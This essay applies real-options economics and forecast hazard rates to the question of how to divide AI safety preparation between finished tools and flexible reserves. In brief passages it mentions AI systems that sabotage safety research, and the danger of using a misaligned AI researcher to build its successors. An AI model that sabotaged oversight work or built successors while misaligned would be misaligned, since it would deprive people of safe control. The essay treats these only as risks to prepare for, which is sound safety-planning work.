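# Real-options reasoning for AI safety preparation when the length of the window is unknown

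## What the preparation problem is and what a real option is

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Many people who work on AI safety expect the most useful safety work to happen just before it arrives, when researchers can directly study early versions of the decisive systems. The window is the period before transformative AI when researchers can study these early versions and safety work can still change the outcome. The window length is the time from when the window opens until further safety work would come too late.

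Funders, laboratories and governments that want to be ready have to act before the window opens, without knowing when it will open or how long it will last. They can finish specific work in advance, or they can build up money, staff and legal powers and decide later how to use them. The preparation problem is how to divide effort between the two. Real-options theory, a part of economics that puts a value on the ability to decide later, is one way to reason about this problem.

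### "Crunch time" in AI safety

AI safety writers often call the window "crunch time". In *How do we prepare for final crunch time?* (2021), Eli Tyre used "final crunch time" for the last few months to few years, and distinguished it from a looser "crunch time" that covers the whole century. Tyre started from a claim then in circulation about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The claim was that it is very hard to know so far ahead which alignment work is any good, but that this will become clearer as the technology gets closer. If most alignment work will happen in the last few years, Tyre reasoned, the main job in 2021 was to equip the people who would do it. The post's suggestions include getting positions close to the leading AI developers, learning about fields that nobody would have time to study later, practicing how to pick up new AI tools, and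 finding out how much rest each researcher needs.

Zach Stein-Perlman's post *Slowing AI: Crunch time* lists reasons why time near the end may be worth more than time now. By then, more powerful AI models help with the research, and people have a better idea of what the critical systems will look like. Laboratories can also bear the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a system safe, because the system exists. Stein-Perlman also expected a more crowded field and perhaps a faster-changing world, and left open how much more the late period is worth, even for a particular goal.

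Researchers near the end will know more about how the technology works, which is a reason to hold resources for them. But *"Endgame safety" for AGI* objects that they will also be severely short of time, under pressure to deploy a system soon. That is a reason to have some of the work done before they start.

### When the window opens, how long it lasts and how clearly anyone sees it

The opening date determines how long resources must be kept ready and which slow projects can finish in time. An evaluation tool that takes three years to build is no use if the window opens and closes within two. Holding a fund for fifteen years means forgoing far more research than holding it for two.

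The length of the window determines how much anyone can do once it opens. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2024, described a plan that the leading AI companies share in outline. When AI systems begin to automate AI research, people would redirect much of that AI labour towards protection against the next, more powerful systems. The plan needs a window that people can notice as they approach it and that lasts at least six months or a year without any special effort to slow things down. It would fail if AI went from a threshold of generality to superintelligence within days or weeks. Cotra also described an unlucky case in which early systems are brilliant at AI research but useless for everything else, including safety work. People might then have both the warning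 and the six months or a year, but little use for the AI labour.

When the window opens and how clearly people will see it open are separate questions. A company far ahead of its competitors could keep its best systems for internal use, along with the evidence of what they can do. Public test scores are weak evidence because each test reaches its ceiling and is replaced by a harder one, and nobody is sure what a perfect score means for danger. Cotra's preferred sign is a measured increase in the speed of a company's own research, which is "very late but also very clear". There may be no moment that everyone agrees on. In April 2026 *It's Crunch Time*, from the podcast newsletter The Cognitive Revolution, said that crunch time was "arguably here now", and readers with the same public facts could have accepted or rejected that judgement.

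A window that is hard to recognise is shorter in practice. If a window lasts twelve months and a foundation recognises it only after five, seven months remain. If the trustees then take three months to agree on spending, four remain. A commenter on Tyre's post asked who would declare crunch time and on what evidence, because debating whether to declare it could use up far too much of the available time.

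### Fixed preparation and flexible capacity

Fixed preparation is work that is completed for a particular use before the window opens and is hard to redirect. One example is a finished software tool that tests whether an AI system sabotages the safety research people give it. The tool is ready on the first day if the systems in the window resemble those its programmers had in mind, but most of the effort is wasted if they differ a good deal.

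Flexible capacity consists of resources, such as money, people, compute or legal authority, that the holder can decide how to use once the window opens. An unspent research fund, for example, can pay for evaluations, security or work that nobody has thought of yet, but it will have produced nothing by the time the window opens.

Some preparations have to be fixed because they take so long. Cotra's example was physical infrastructure and stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines, which AI systems in the window may not do much to help produce. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* similarly argues for starting early on the training data and evaluations needed to automate high-level strategic research, because the job could be large. For flexible capacity, Cotra and the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, discussed whether Open Philanthropy should hold billions of dollars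 in reserve to spend very quickly on AI labour during crunch time.

Flexibility has a cost even when it works. In a 1939 passage quoted in *Flexibility and Competition in U.S. Food Manufacturing Industries* (Weiss, 2001), the economist George Stigler wrote that a plant certain to run at one level of output "will surely have lower costs at that output" than a plant designed to run passably at anything from half that level to double it. Stigler measured flexibility by how steeply the cost of an additional unit climbs as output rises; in a flexible plant it climbs slowly. In Weiss's model, the flexible technology has a fixed cost that the inflexible one avoids, and a firm chooses flexibility only if that cost is low enough. By analogy, a million dollars spent early on the right evaluation tool should achieve more than a million dollars held back and spent in a hurry on the same tool. Holding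 the money back is an advantage when the early choice would have been the wrong tool.

### A real option in everyday life

A real option is the ability, without the obligation, to take a costly action after learning more. It is called "real" to distinguish it from the options investors trade on shares. The underlying asset may be a factory, a patent or a research programme.

A couple are waiting to hear whether one of them has got a job in another city. They have found a flat there, and a year's lease costs £12,000. For a non-refundable £300, the landlord agrees to hold the flat for a month at the stated rent. The £300 is the premium, the cost of creating an option and keeping it available. Signing the lease exercises (uses) the option, which expires at the end of the month. After that, the landlord can let the flat to anyone. If the job comes through, the couple sign, and they have paid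 £300 more than they would have with perfect foresight. If it doesn't, they have lost £300 but avoided a £12,000 lease. *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management*, a review of the field by Trigeorgis and Reuer (2017), puts this asymmetry at the core of the idea: the holder goes ahead only when doing so is beneficial.

For an unspent research fund, the premium is mostly the research the money would have paid for in the meantime, plus the cost of keeping people ready to spend it well. Spending the money exercises the option, which expires when the window closes.

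Trigeorgis and Reuer warn against using the term "options approach" loosely, as when a firm applies it to a collection of small projects, none of which gives it a clear right to anything. The same warning applies to intentions. A laboratory that plans to move its AI labour to safety work when the time comes holds an option only if it will be able to do so. Cotra observed that the companies with such plans had made no quantitative claims about how much labour they would move, and would be under tremendous competitive pressure at the time. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether these companies hold an option.

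### When waiting has value

If the couple could cancel the lease at any time for free, or already knew that the job was theirs, they could sign today and save the £300 fee. If the employer won't decide for two months, the hold will run out before the news comes, and the fee will have bought them nothing. So waiting has value when the choice is hard to reverse, the future is uncertain, and information arrives in time to be used. The condition about information is easy to overlook. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, says that delay gains nothing when the ignorance can't be resolved.

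Preparations for the window meet these conditions to different degrees. Researcher-years spent on a specialised evaluation tool cannot be recovered, whereas a capable generalist can change topic within weeks, so there is much less reason to delay hiring one. It is doubtful whether waiting will bring useful information in time. A funder who expects to learn which safety methods work, but only after the window has closed, has no option-value reason to hold money back.

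Even when all the conditions hold, waiting can be the wrong choice, because delay causes losses too. The OECD chapter discusses the argument that governments should postpone action on global warming until the science improves. Postponement avoids irrecoverable spending, but it also lets warming continue, which may be irreversible too. AI preparation involves both kinds of loss, since neither money spent on the wrong tool nor a year in which nobody built the right one can be recovered. Option theory therefore has no general bias towards waiting, and the rule for committing, which means making a choice that is hard to undo, has to weigh both losses.

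The value of flexibility depends on the quality of information as well as its timing. In standard theory, more uncertainty makes flexibility more valuable, but *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* presents a model with noisy signals in which, under some conditions, greater uncertainty makes committing to one path more effective than staying flexible. If the opening of the window is hard to detect, flexible capacity loses some of its advantage because its holders may misread the evidence they were waiting for.

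### Origins of the theory

Economists worked out the value of waiting in two separate literatures. The environmental one began in 1974 with Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and an independent paper by Claude Henry. They studied whether to develop wild land when development is permanent and the benefits of preservation are still unclear. Cost-benefit analysts usually replaced the uncertain future benefits with their average and compared totals, which leaves out what people will learn. Fisher (1997) later acknowledged in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that "generations" of analysts, himself included, had done this.

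The OECD chapter illustrates this with invented figures for a forest that could be cleared for farmland. If the forest turns out to hold valuable genetic information, waiting and then preserving it is worth 320, while waiting and then clearing it is worth 140. If it turns out to hold little, preserving is worth 60 and clearing is still worth 140. An owner who waits can get 320 in the first case and 140 in the second, while an owner who must decide today has to choose between the uncertain return from preservation and the certain return from farming. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value that comes from learning "quasi-option value".

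The other literature grew out of finance. Stewart Myers coined the term "real options" in 1977. In *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, Jones and Ostroy (1984) related the value of flexibility to how much information a decision-maker expects to receive. They applied the idea to people who hold liquid assets, whose position is close to that of a foundation with an unspent fund. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) studied when to start an irreversible project whose costs and benefits both fluctuate. In their simulations, with reasonable assumptions, it was best to wait until the benefits were twice the costs, so a project that only broke even would be postponed. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) gave the approach its first detailed book-length treatment. They counted the lost option to wait for new information as part of the cost of investing, and Pindyck also described an irreversible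 investment as "killing" that option.

Fisher argued in 1997 that quasi-option value and Dixit and Pindyck's option value are formally equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, found them related but distinct. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the land is left untouched, while Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the net value of leaving it untouched. The net measure is closer to what a funder needs, because what the funder learns by waiting could be very valuable but still worth less than the research the money would have bought in the meantime.

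### How an option on preparation differs from a financial one

These economists wrote about land and factories, and neither Tyre nor Stein-Perlman used option theory. Little published work applies option theory to AI preparation, so most of what the theory implies for it rests on analogy. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, examined how far such analogies hold in business. A share option fits the theory because its holder cannot change the share's value and can look up its price at any time. They argued that treating an investment as an option becomes more problematic the further the investment departs from those features.

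AI safety preparation differs greatly from financial options. No market quotes a price for a trained evaluation team or an unused legal power, so the holder has to estimate its value. Pricing methods can make that estimate more rigorous but cannot replace it. The holder's own actions also affect the value. Adner and Levinthal contrast "wait and see", where news arrives by itself, with "act and see", where a firm learns by investing. Much of what anyone will know about good safety methods comes from people working on them now, so a funder who withheld all funding would also hold back some of that information.

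Adner and Levinthal note that, unlike share options, most options on strategic opportunities have no stated expiry date, and a competitor's move can end them without warning. The preparation window could also close without warning if one company decided to press ahead. Other things equal, an option is worth more the longer it has to run, so people who overestimate the time left will also overvalue their flexible capacity.

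The holder may also be unable to exercise the option, sometimes for internal reasons. Cotra described how a grant proposal at Open Philanthropy starts with a fairly junior employee and goes through two, three or sometimes four layers of approval, a process that nobody would trust with a billion-dollar decision. Wiblin could imagine donors dithering for a long time, afraid of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. Other obstacles are outside the holder's control. The leading AI company might decline to sell access to its best systems during the window, or ask a price that no foundation could pay. An investor who exercises a share option has a counterparty who must deliver the shares at the agreed price, but a foundation with a research fund has no such claim on anyone's compute.

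## Putting numbers on when the window opens and how long it lasts

A funder comparing early spending with a reserve needs to estimate the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that the window opens given that it hasn't opened yet, and the distribution of window lengths, which gives a probability for each possible length. Forecasters mostly publish dates for AI milestones, so the funder has to decide which milestones mark the start and end of the window and then convert the dates into these estimates.

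### Which end of the window a milestone marks

Forecasts that appear to disagree are often about different events. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists six such events in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including the arrival of a system with particular abilities, AI taking over AI research, and a point of no return after which human decisions can no longer change what happens. The window closes at the point of no return.

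The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts dates for a series of milestones defined in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). One is an automated coder, which can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. Another is a superhuman AI researcher, which makes the company's human researchers obsolete as well. The model also defines "top-expert-dominating AI" as at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as far better than the best humans at those tasks.

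The arrival of the automated coder is a reasonable marker for the window's opening, because researchers can then study a system that will help build the decisive ones. Anyone who thinks today's systems are already similar enough would put the opening earlier. The window probably closes between the superhuman researcher and superintelligence, a range that includes top-expert-dominating AI.

### Current forecasts

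Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, gave one of the slower forecasts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). His median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. By transformative AI, he means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2026 and published as *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he called this point "the deadline for alignment". Plans should pay off before then, so his forecast is about when the window closes. In the interview, he kept the 2038 median but could not rule out nine months.

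The AI Futures Project expects much earlier dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028, and described a superhuman AI researcher as likely in 2027. The main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

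Other writers moved in the same direction that month, though not always as far. Mowshowitz put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

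Ord's figures come from an interview four months before METR's report, so they do not reflect its findings. But the report is about the speed of AI research, and Ord expects delay partly because nobody knows how many more abilities AI must master, a question that faster research does not settle. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, whereas Ord states no such condition.

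### Converting a forecast into a hazard rate

If the hazard rate is a constant *h* per year, the chance that the event has not happened after *t* years is exp(−*h* × *t*), where exp is the exponential function. At a rate of 0.2 per year, the chance that nothing happens in a given month is about 1 − 0.2/12, or 98.3%, so the chance that nothing happens for sixty months, or five years, is about 36%. As the intervals get shorter, the five-year figure approaches exp(−1), or about 37%.

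Running the formula backwards turns a forecast into a rate. If the chance of the event within *t* years is *p*, then

*h* = −ln(1 − *p*) / *t*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the rate is −ln(0.8)/5, or about 0.045 a year. The AI Futures Project's 35 to 65% covers the period of nearly fourteen months from its update to the start of 2028, which gives roughly 0.4 to 0.9 a year. A rate of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance within a year. It means a 59% chance, because the rate applies only to the cases in which the event has not yet happened.

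Both of these rates are for the window's closing. For its opening, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the date by which each forecaster thought an automated coder was as likely as not to exist. The table converts those August medians in the same way.

| Forecast | Milestone | End of the window | Chance and date | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
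| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | Opening | 50% by November 2027 | 0.55 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | Opening | 50% by January 2029 | 0.29 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | Opening | 50% by January 2030 | 0.20 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | Close | 35–65% before 2028 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | Close | 20% within five years | 0.045 |

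The rates the three forecasters gave in August are now too low to reflect their views. In November, all three thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and an automated coder should arrive no later than that. This implies a rate of at least 0.6 for the window's opening.

A planner who prefers Ord's forecast has to work back from the window's close to its opening. If the window lasts a year and a half, a 1 in 5 chance that it closes within five years means a 1 in 5 chance that it opens within three and a half. The rate for the opening is then about 0.064 per year, compared with 0.045 for the close.

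### The chance that a preparation is ready in time

The lead time of a preparation is how long it takes before it is of use. With a constant hazard rate, the chance that a preparation with lead time *T* is ready in time is

exp(−*h* × *T*)

At a rate of 0.2 per year, the chance of finishing in time is 82% for work with a lead time of one year and 37% for work with a lead time of five years. The relevant rate is that of the window opening if researchers need the tool on the first day, and that of the window closing if the work helps at any time before then.

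Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, sell to a publisher, write, publish and have an effect. With a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have had. Ord had once thought it was too late to write another book, but later decided that the argument for this was weaker than it had seemed. But the result depends heavily on the forecast.

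| Hazard rate per year | Ready in 6 months | Ready in 1 year | Ready in 2 years | Ready in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 98% | 96% | 91% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 82% | 67% | 37% |
| 0.4 | 82% | 67% | 45% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 64% | 41% | 17% | 1% |

By the same formula, a five-year project has the same expected value as a one-year project only if it would be exp(4 × *h*) times as valuable if finished in time. That factor is 1.2 at Ord's rate, 2.2 at a rate of 0.2, 5 at 0.4 and 37 at 0.9. In the July interview, Ord allowed that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, and argued that a project with 10 or 100 times the impact would easily make up for it. Ten times the impact would not be enough at a rate of 0.9, where the project would need 37 times.

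### When the rate changes over time

A constant rate is a convenient approximation over a few years but a poor fit over decades. Ord's percentiles imply a rate of about 0.035 a year for the first three years, between 0.06 and 0.07 from then until 2038, and less than 0.02 after that. The later drop fits Ord's view that if scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, better algorithms alone may not be enough. Lifland's August forecast has a similar shape. A constant rate of 0.2 would make an automated coder 90% likely by about 2038, but Lifland's 90% date was October 2070. After January 2030, the rate implied by Lifland's forecast drops to about 0.04. A foundation that reaches 2030 without an automated coder should therefore lower the rate it assumes.

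When the rate varies, *h* × *T* in the formula becomes the sum of the yearly rates up to the lead time.

Planners who give weight to several forecasters should average the probabilities rather than the rates. Suppose a funder gives equal weight to Ord's rate of 0.045 and to a rate of 0.6, which is within the AI Futures range. A five-year project has an 80% chance of being in time under the first forecast and 5% under the second, so its overall chance is 42%. Averaging the rates would give 20%. The results differ because the forecasts are competing hypotheses, and at most one of them is right. If five years pass without the event, the weight on the faster forecast should fall from 50% to about 6%.

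New evidence can change the rates much sooner than that. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. By August it was November 2027. The corresponding hazard rate tripled in under eight months, from about 0.18 to 0.55, so a spending plan should include the date of the forecast it uses.

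### How long the window lasts

Estimates of length come from research on "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *AI 2027* depicted AI going from full coding automation to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the same transition would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to lengthen it, before counting any speed-up from automated research. METR's report suggests a shorter transition. Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

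The length of the window is better described by a distribution than by a single figure, which hides most of the uncertainty. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within one year and a 60% chance that it would do so within three, which leaves a 40% chance of more than three years. On these estimates, if a foundation needs a year to turn its reserve into working research, there is a 30% chance that the window closes first.

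Other estimates are slower, or start from an earlier point. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy gave a median estimate of three years between AI that can perform 20% of tasks and AI that can perform all of them. Much of that period may come before the automated coder, so the figure is not directly comparable with Lifland's. Ord thinks self-improving AI will probably not cause an intelligence explosion, because progress may flatten as problems get harder. He also expects even a superintelligent system to need six months to twenty years, depending on the job, to perform at a senior level. That delay would lengthen the window if the danger comes from AI spread through the economy, but not if a company loses control of a system in its own data centre.

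*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains how Halstead adjusted the model's output at both extremes. Halstead allowed for automated chip research and production by capping the time from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI at two, five or ten years, or leaving it uncapped, with equal probability. Halstead also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations to allow for unknown steps that must happen in sequence. The group had already made very fast takeoffs less likely by counting the time needed to train a new model before an improved algorithm is useful.

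All these estimates may overstate the time available for safety work, because the window can close before the final milestone. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. If building successors with a misaligned AI is irreversible, the window closes when a company does it, possibly long before superintelligence.

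The estimates also assume that development proceeds at full speed. Governments could lengthen the window by slowing development. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the AI Futures Project's proposal "Plan A" would replace the race with roughly a decade of slower development.

### Why an early window is likely to be a short one

When the window opens and how long it lasts probably depend on some of the same things. If AI is very effective at speeding up AI research, the automated coder will arrive sooner and the time from there to superintelligence will be shorter. Ord doubts that an intelligence explosion is likely but makes a similar connection. If transformative AI arrived within two years, Ord would bet that a laboratory had recklessly set off self-improvement.

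The AI Futures model describes takeoff speed partly by comparing how long AI takes to double the speed of AI research with how long the previous doubling took. This comparison counts only improvements in "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Each doubling takes 20% longer than the last with the median settings from December 2025, but about 30% less time with the settings behind *AI 2027*. If the first doubling took six months, the first five would take about 45 months in total with the December 2025 settings and 17 months with the *AI 2027* settings.

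About 17% of all the model's simulations were at least as fast as the *AI 2027* settings, compared with 35% of those in which AI reached superhuman coding in 2027. The higher share is weaker evidence than it looks, because the modellers assumed in advance that coding ability and research taste tend to improve together, and the simulations don't test that assumption.

A planner who treats the window's opening date and its length as independent will expect too much from flexible capacity in early scenarios. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the window opens within eighteen months, and that 30% of windows last less than a year. A foundation is building an evaluation tool that takes eighteen months, and it holds a reserve that takes a year to deploy. If opening date and length are independent, the reserve comes too late in 30% of the early scenarios. There is then a 9% chance (30% of 30%) that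 the tool is unfinished when the window opens and the reserve also comes too late.

Now suppose short windows are twice as common among early openings as they are overall, roughly the ratio in the simulations. The reserve then comes too late in 60% of the early scenarios, and the chance of both failures doubles to 18%. The reserve's overall chance of arriving in time is still 70%, because late windows are longer in this example. A planner who looked only at the overall figure would miss that the reserve is least reliable when the tool is unfinished.

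Kokotajlo was not sure the correlation is right. If AI takes longer to arrive, far more computing power will have accumulated by then, and the first systems to cross the threshold could improve extremely quickly. Late windows may therefore be short too, but this is no reason to expect early windows to be longer.

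## Sorting preparations into fixed and flexible

A foundation with an unfinished tool and a reserve it can't spend quickly will be poorly prepared if the window opens early. Most planners can choose among more than two kinds of preparation, and many of these are partly fixed and partly flexible. For example, a researcher can change topics within weeks but takes years to train, and money can pay for almost anything but usually takes time to spend.

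### Six questions about each preparation

A planner can sort preparations by asking the same six questions about each one.

1. How costly is it to redirect? The answer is the share of the effort that would go to waste if the systems in the window differed from those the planner expected.
2. How long is its lead time? Anything that takes longer than the window has to start before the window opens.
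3. How fast does it lose relevance? A test that suits one generation of AI models may reveal little about the next.
4. What does it cost to keep? The cost includes salaries and updates, and also whatever the same resources would have achieved elsewhere.
5. How far can it grow inside the window? Planners can postpone most of what they could multiply in a few weeks.
6. In which window lengths does it pay? Some preparations are useful on the first day, while others need months of further work.

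The table applies the questions to seven common preparations, roughly in order from fixed to flexible. The answers are judgements, not measurements. A short window here lasts less than six months and a long one more than two years.

| Preparation | Cost of redirecting | Lead time | Loss of relevance | Cost of keeping | Growth inside the window | Windows in which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
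| Detailed response plans | High: a plan for one scenario is little help in another | Weeks to months | Fast, often within a year | Low: revisions and rehearsals | Little, because nobody has time to plan | Mainly short |
| Evaluation and monitoring tools | High for a specific test, lower for shared software | Months to three years | Fast, as models change | Moderate: refitting to each new model | Large, if a working version exists | Short and medium |
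| Organisations | Moderate | One to several years | Slow | High: salaries and management | Slow, because hiring takes months | All, if already running |
| Legal authority | Low within its wording, very high outside it | Years | Slow, though definitions date | Low on paper, higher with trained staff | Almost none | All, if already in force |
| Trained researchers | Low for generalists, higher for specialists | One to five years | Slow for judgement, fast for technical detail | High, but they do useful work meanwhile | Little, except through AI assistants | All |
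| Reserved compute | Low | Months to years | Moderate, as chips age | High, less any rent | Little, if prices rise | All, if the best models will run on it |
| Money | Very low | None to hold, months to spend well | Slow, unless prices rise | The research it would have paid for | Only as fast as people can approve and use it | Medium and long; short only with prior arrangements |

Whether a preparation is fixed or flexible depends on how hard it is to redirect, but its lead time determines when to start. Researchers and legal authority are fairly flexible, yet they take years to build, so a planner who wants them in a short window has to begin well before it. Leong (2022), in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, similarly argued that outreach projects for recruitment achieve much less when little time remains, because they take a long time to reach their full effect.

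Detailed response plans are narrow but quick to write, so planners can leave the details until the important systems are about to appear. The hardest cases are both narrow and slow, such as a security feature that manufacturers have to build into AI chips. Manufacturers may build the wrong feature if they start early, but they may miss the window if they wait for better information.

### Why the timing of work changes its value

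Toby Ord examined the timing of work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group. He described one effect that favours working later and four that favour working sooner.

Nearsightedness is the effect that favours delay. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how best to tackle it. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, then find that another risk was greater, that regulation mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Nearsightedness most reduces the value of work that is hard to redirect and quickly loses relevance. It has little effect on the value of money or political influence, because people can apply these to whatever turns out to matter.

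Course setting, or checking whether a whole effort is heading in the right direction, is worth doing early. Ord imagined a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it needs generalists. Each year of delay adds more specialists, so course setting is most valuable when people and projects are hard to redirect.

Self-improvement, such as taking a degree or making an organisation more efficient, is also more valuable the earlier it happens. Ord counted only lasting gains that need little upkeep, so the questions to ask are whether a gain will stay relevant and how much upkeep it will need.

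Growth means using labour now to obtain more labour later, for example by investing money or recruiting people who recruit others. It is most valuable for resources that cannot grow much inside the window, such as experienced researchers, because a field that will need five hundred of them cannot find them in six months.

Serial depth is the need to finish one stage before starting the next, as with the floors of a skyscraper. It sets a minimum lead time and limits how much extra workers can speed things up. Ord was least certain about this effect and knew of no business examples involving more than a couple of years. Cotra described the same limit for AI labour in the interview with 80,000 Hours. A hundred AI systems can search for the next insight in parallel, but if a solution needs three or four insights in sequence, they still have to find them one after another.

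Ord thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 was less than a tenth as valuable as it would be later, and that work on growth or course setting was ten times as valuable as other work. Both figures were guesses that depended on how much time was left. His essay cited a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers.

The case for growth is much weaker with only a few years left. Ord suggested that an early hour of movement building could produce a hundred hours later. A movement growing 20% a year would take about 25 years to do that. It would grow by only 44% in two years, and about ninefold in the twelve years to Ord's current median of 2038. A planner who expects the window by 2028 therefore has little reason to follow the 2014 priorities, and nearsightedness is also less of a problem over so short a period. Ord anticipated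 this change and suggested that the best career advice might move over the decades from movement building to flexible resources and then to specialist technical work.

Even in 2014, Ord made exceptions for some specific research. Early studies can show whether a risk is credible, and they can attract academics and donors who would lose interest in a purely abstract cause. They then mainly help to steer or grow the field, even if their technical results become obsolete.

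### Which challenges can wait for AI help

People may also put off work because they expect AI to do it far more easily later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers a sceptic who would prepare only for alignment. The sceptic argues that a misaligned superintelligence will take over, so no other preparation will matter, while an aligned one can solve the remaining problems.

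MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning in some cases. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, extra spending on manual searches for drugs will make a difference only until it does. They would also postpone most preparation for nanotechnology, but they want at least a few people to develop expertise in it now, which in option terms means paying those people's salaries as a small premium.

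A challenge should not be left to later AI if it arises before that AI can help. For example, people could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power, because the same people would control it.

Some challenges that arise late can only be dealt with early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major agreements on the use of space by around 2027, and the last significant agreement has lasted almost sixty years. New treaties can take years to negotiate, even with AI advice. Political leaders and chief executives usually serve for years, so early choices influence who is in charge when superintelligence arrives.

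Other opportunities exist only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could agree now that whichever builds superintelligence first will share the benefits. A cautious government would prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one country has won, it has no incentive to share. In most option problems, new information is the reason to wait, but here learning who has won removes the chance of a deal. The agreement would also have to bind the eventual winner, which is very hard to arrange.

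Early work can also make AI help available sooner. Researchers can collect the data that a useful system will need, and governments can change procurement rules that prevent officials from using the best models. When progress is very fast, getting that help a few months earlier could mean having it before the problem arises.

This deferral test works better as a discount than as a yes-or-no filter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will do a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that AI won't help. Early work on the question then keeps about half its value, or about a tenth if the chance of AI help is 90%. A funder's best project is often more than twice as good as the next best, so a 50% chance of later AI help is not enough to rule it out.

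A funder should also be cautious about assigning a probability as high as 90%. The company with the best AI may not share it, or the AI may be good at engineering long before it is good at strategy. People may need the answer sooner than they expect.

### How much early work is worth a day in the window

If AI will do most of the research in the window, human research now may seem to matter little. The short forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* traces this conclusion to an assumption about how human and AI work combine.

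In the additive model, human and AI research contribute to one total. If AI does a hundred times as much as people do, a 10% increase in human research raises the total by about 0.1%. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's research, so output is proportional to human understanding multiplied by AI effort. A 10% increase in human understanding raises output by 10%.

One commenter on the post argued that human supervision will not limit research for long, and that a longer-lasting obstacle would be that companies cannot safely use their most powerful models. Work on scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people supervise AI whose work they cannot fully check, would then help with every research topic. Another commenter objected that nobody can scientifically measure the chance of catastrophe, so nobody can show that such methods make a more powerful model as safe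 as a weaker one.

Other safety researchers agree that most of the important work will happen late, but think this makes early work more valuable. During the window, there may be few researchers with access to the decisive systems, and every day of delay may cost a company a lot of money. They conclude that it is worth spending months of work now to save days later.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the exchange rate, meaning how many days of work now are worth one day in the window. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (Clymer, 2025) gives the example of AI assistance that makes safety research ten times faster for eight months, producing about six years of progress. The exchange rate in that example is ten, but spending three months now to save three days in the window would need a rate of at least thirty.

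The calculation changes if many people benefit from the early work. In an invented example, three people spend three months each, or nine person-months in total, writing software for checking AI-run experiments. If it saves a hundred researchers three days each in the window, the total is 300 person-days, or about ten person-months. At an exchange rate of one, that is already slightly more than the time spent. At a rate of ten, the time saved is worth about eleven times the time spent, or almost three times if there is only a one-in-four chance that the software is ready and still relevant. If only the three people who wrote it use it, they save nine person-days, which at a rate of ten is worth only a third of the time spent.

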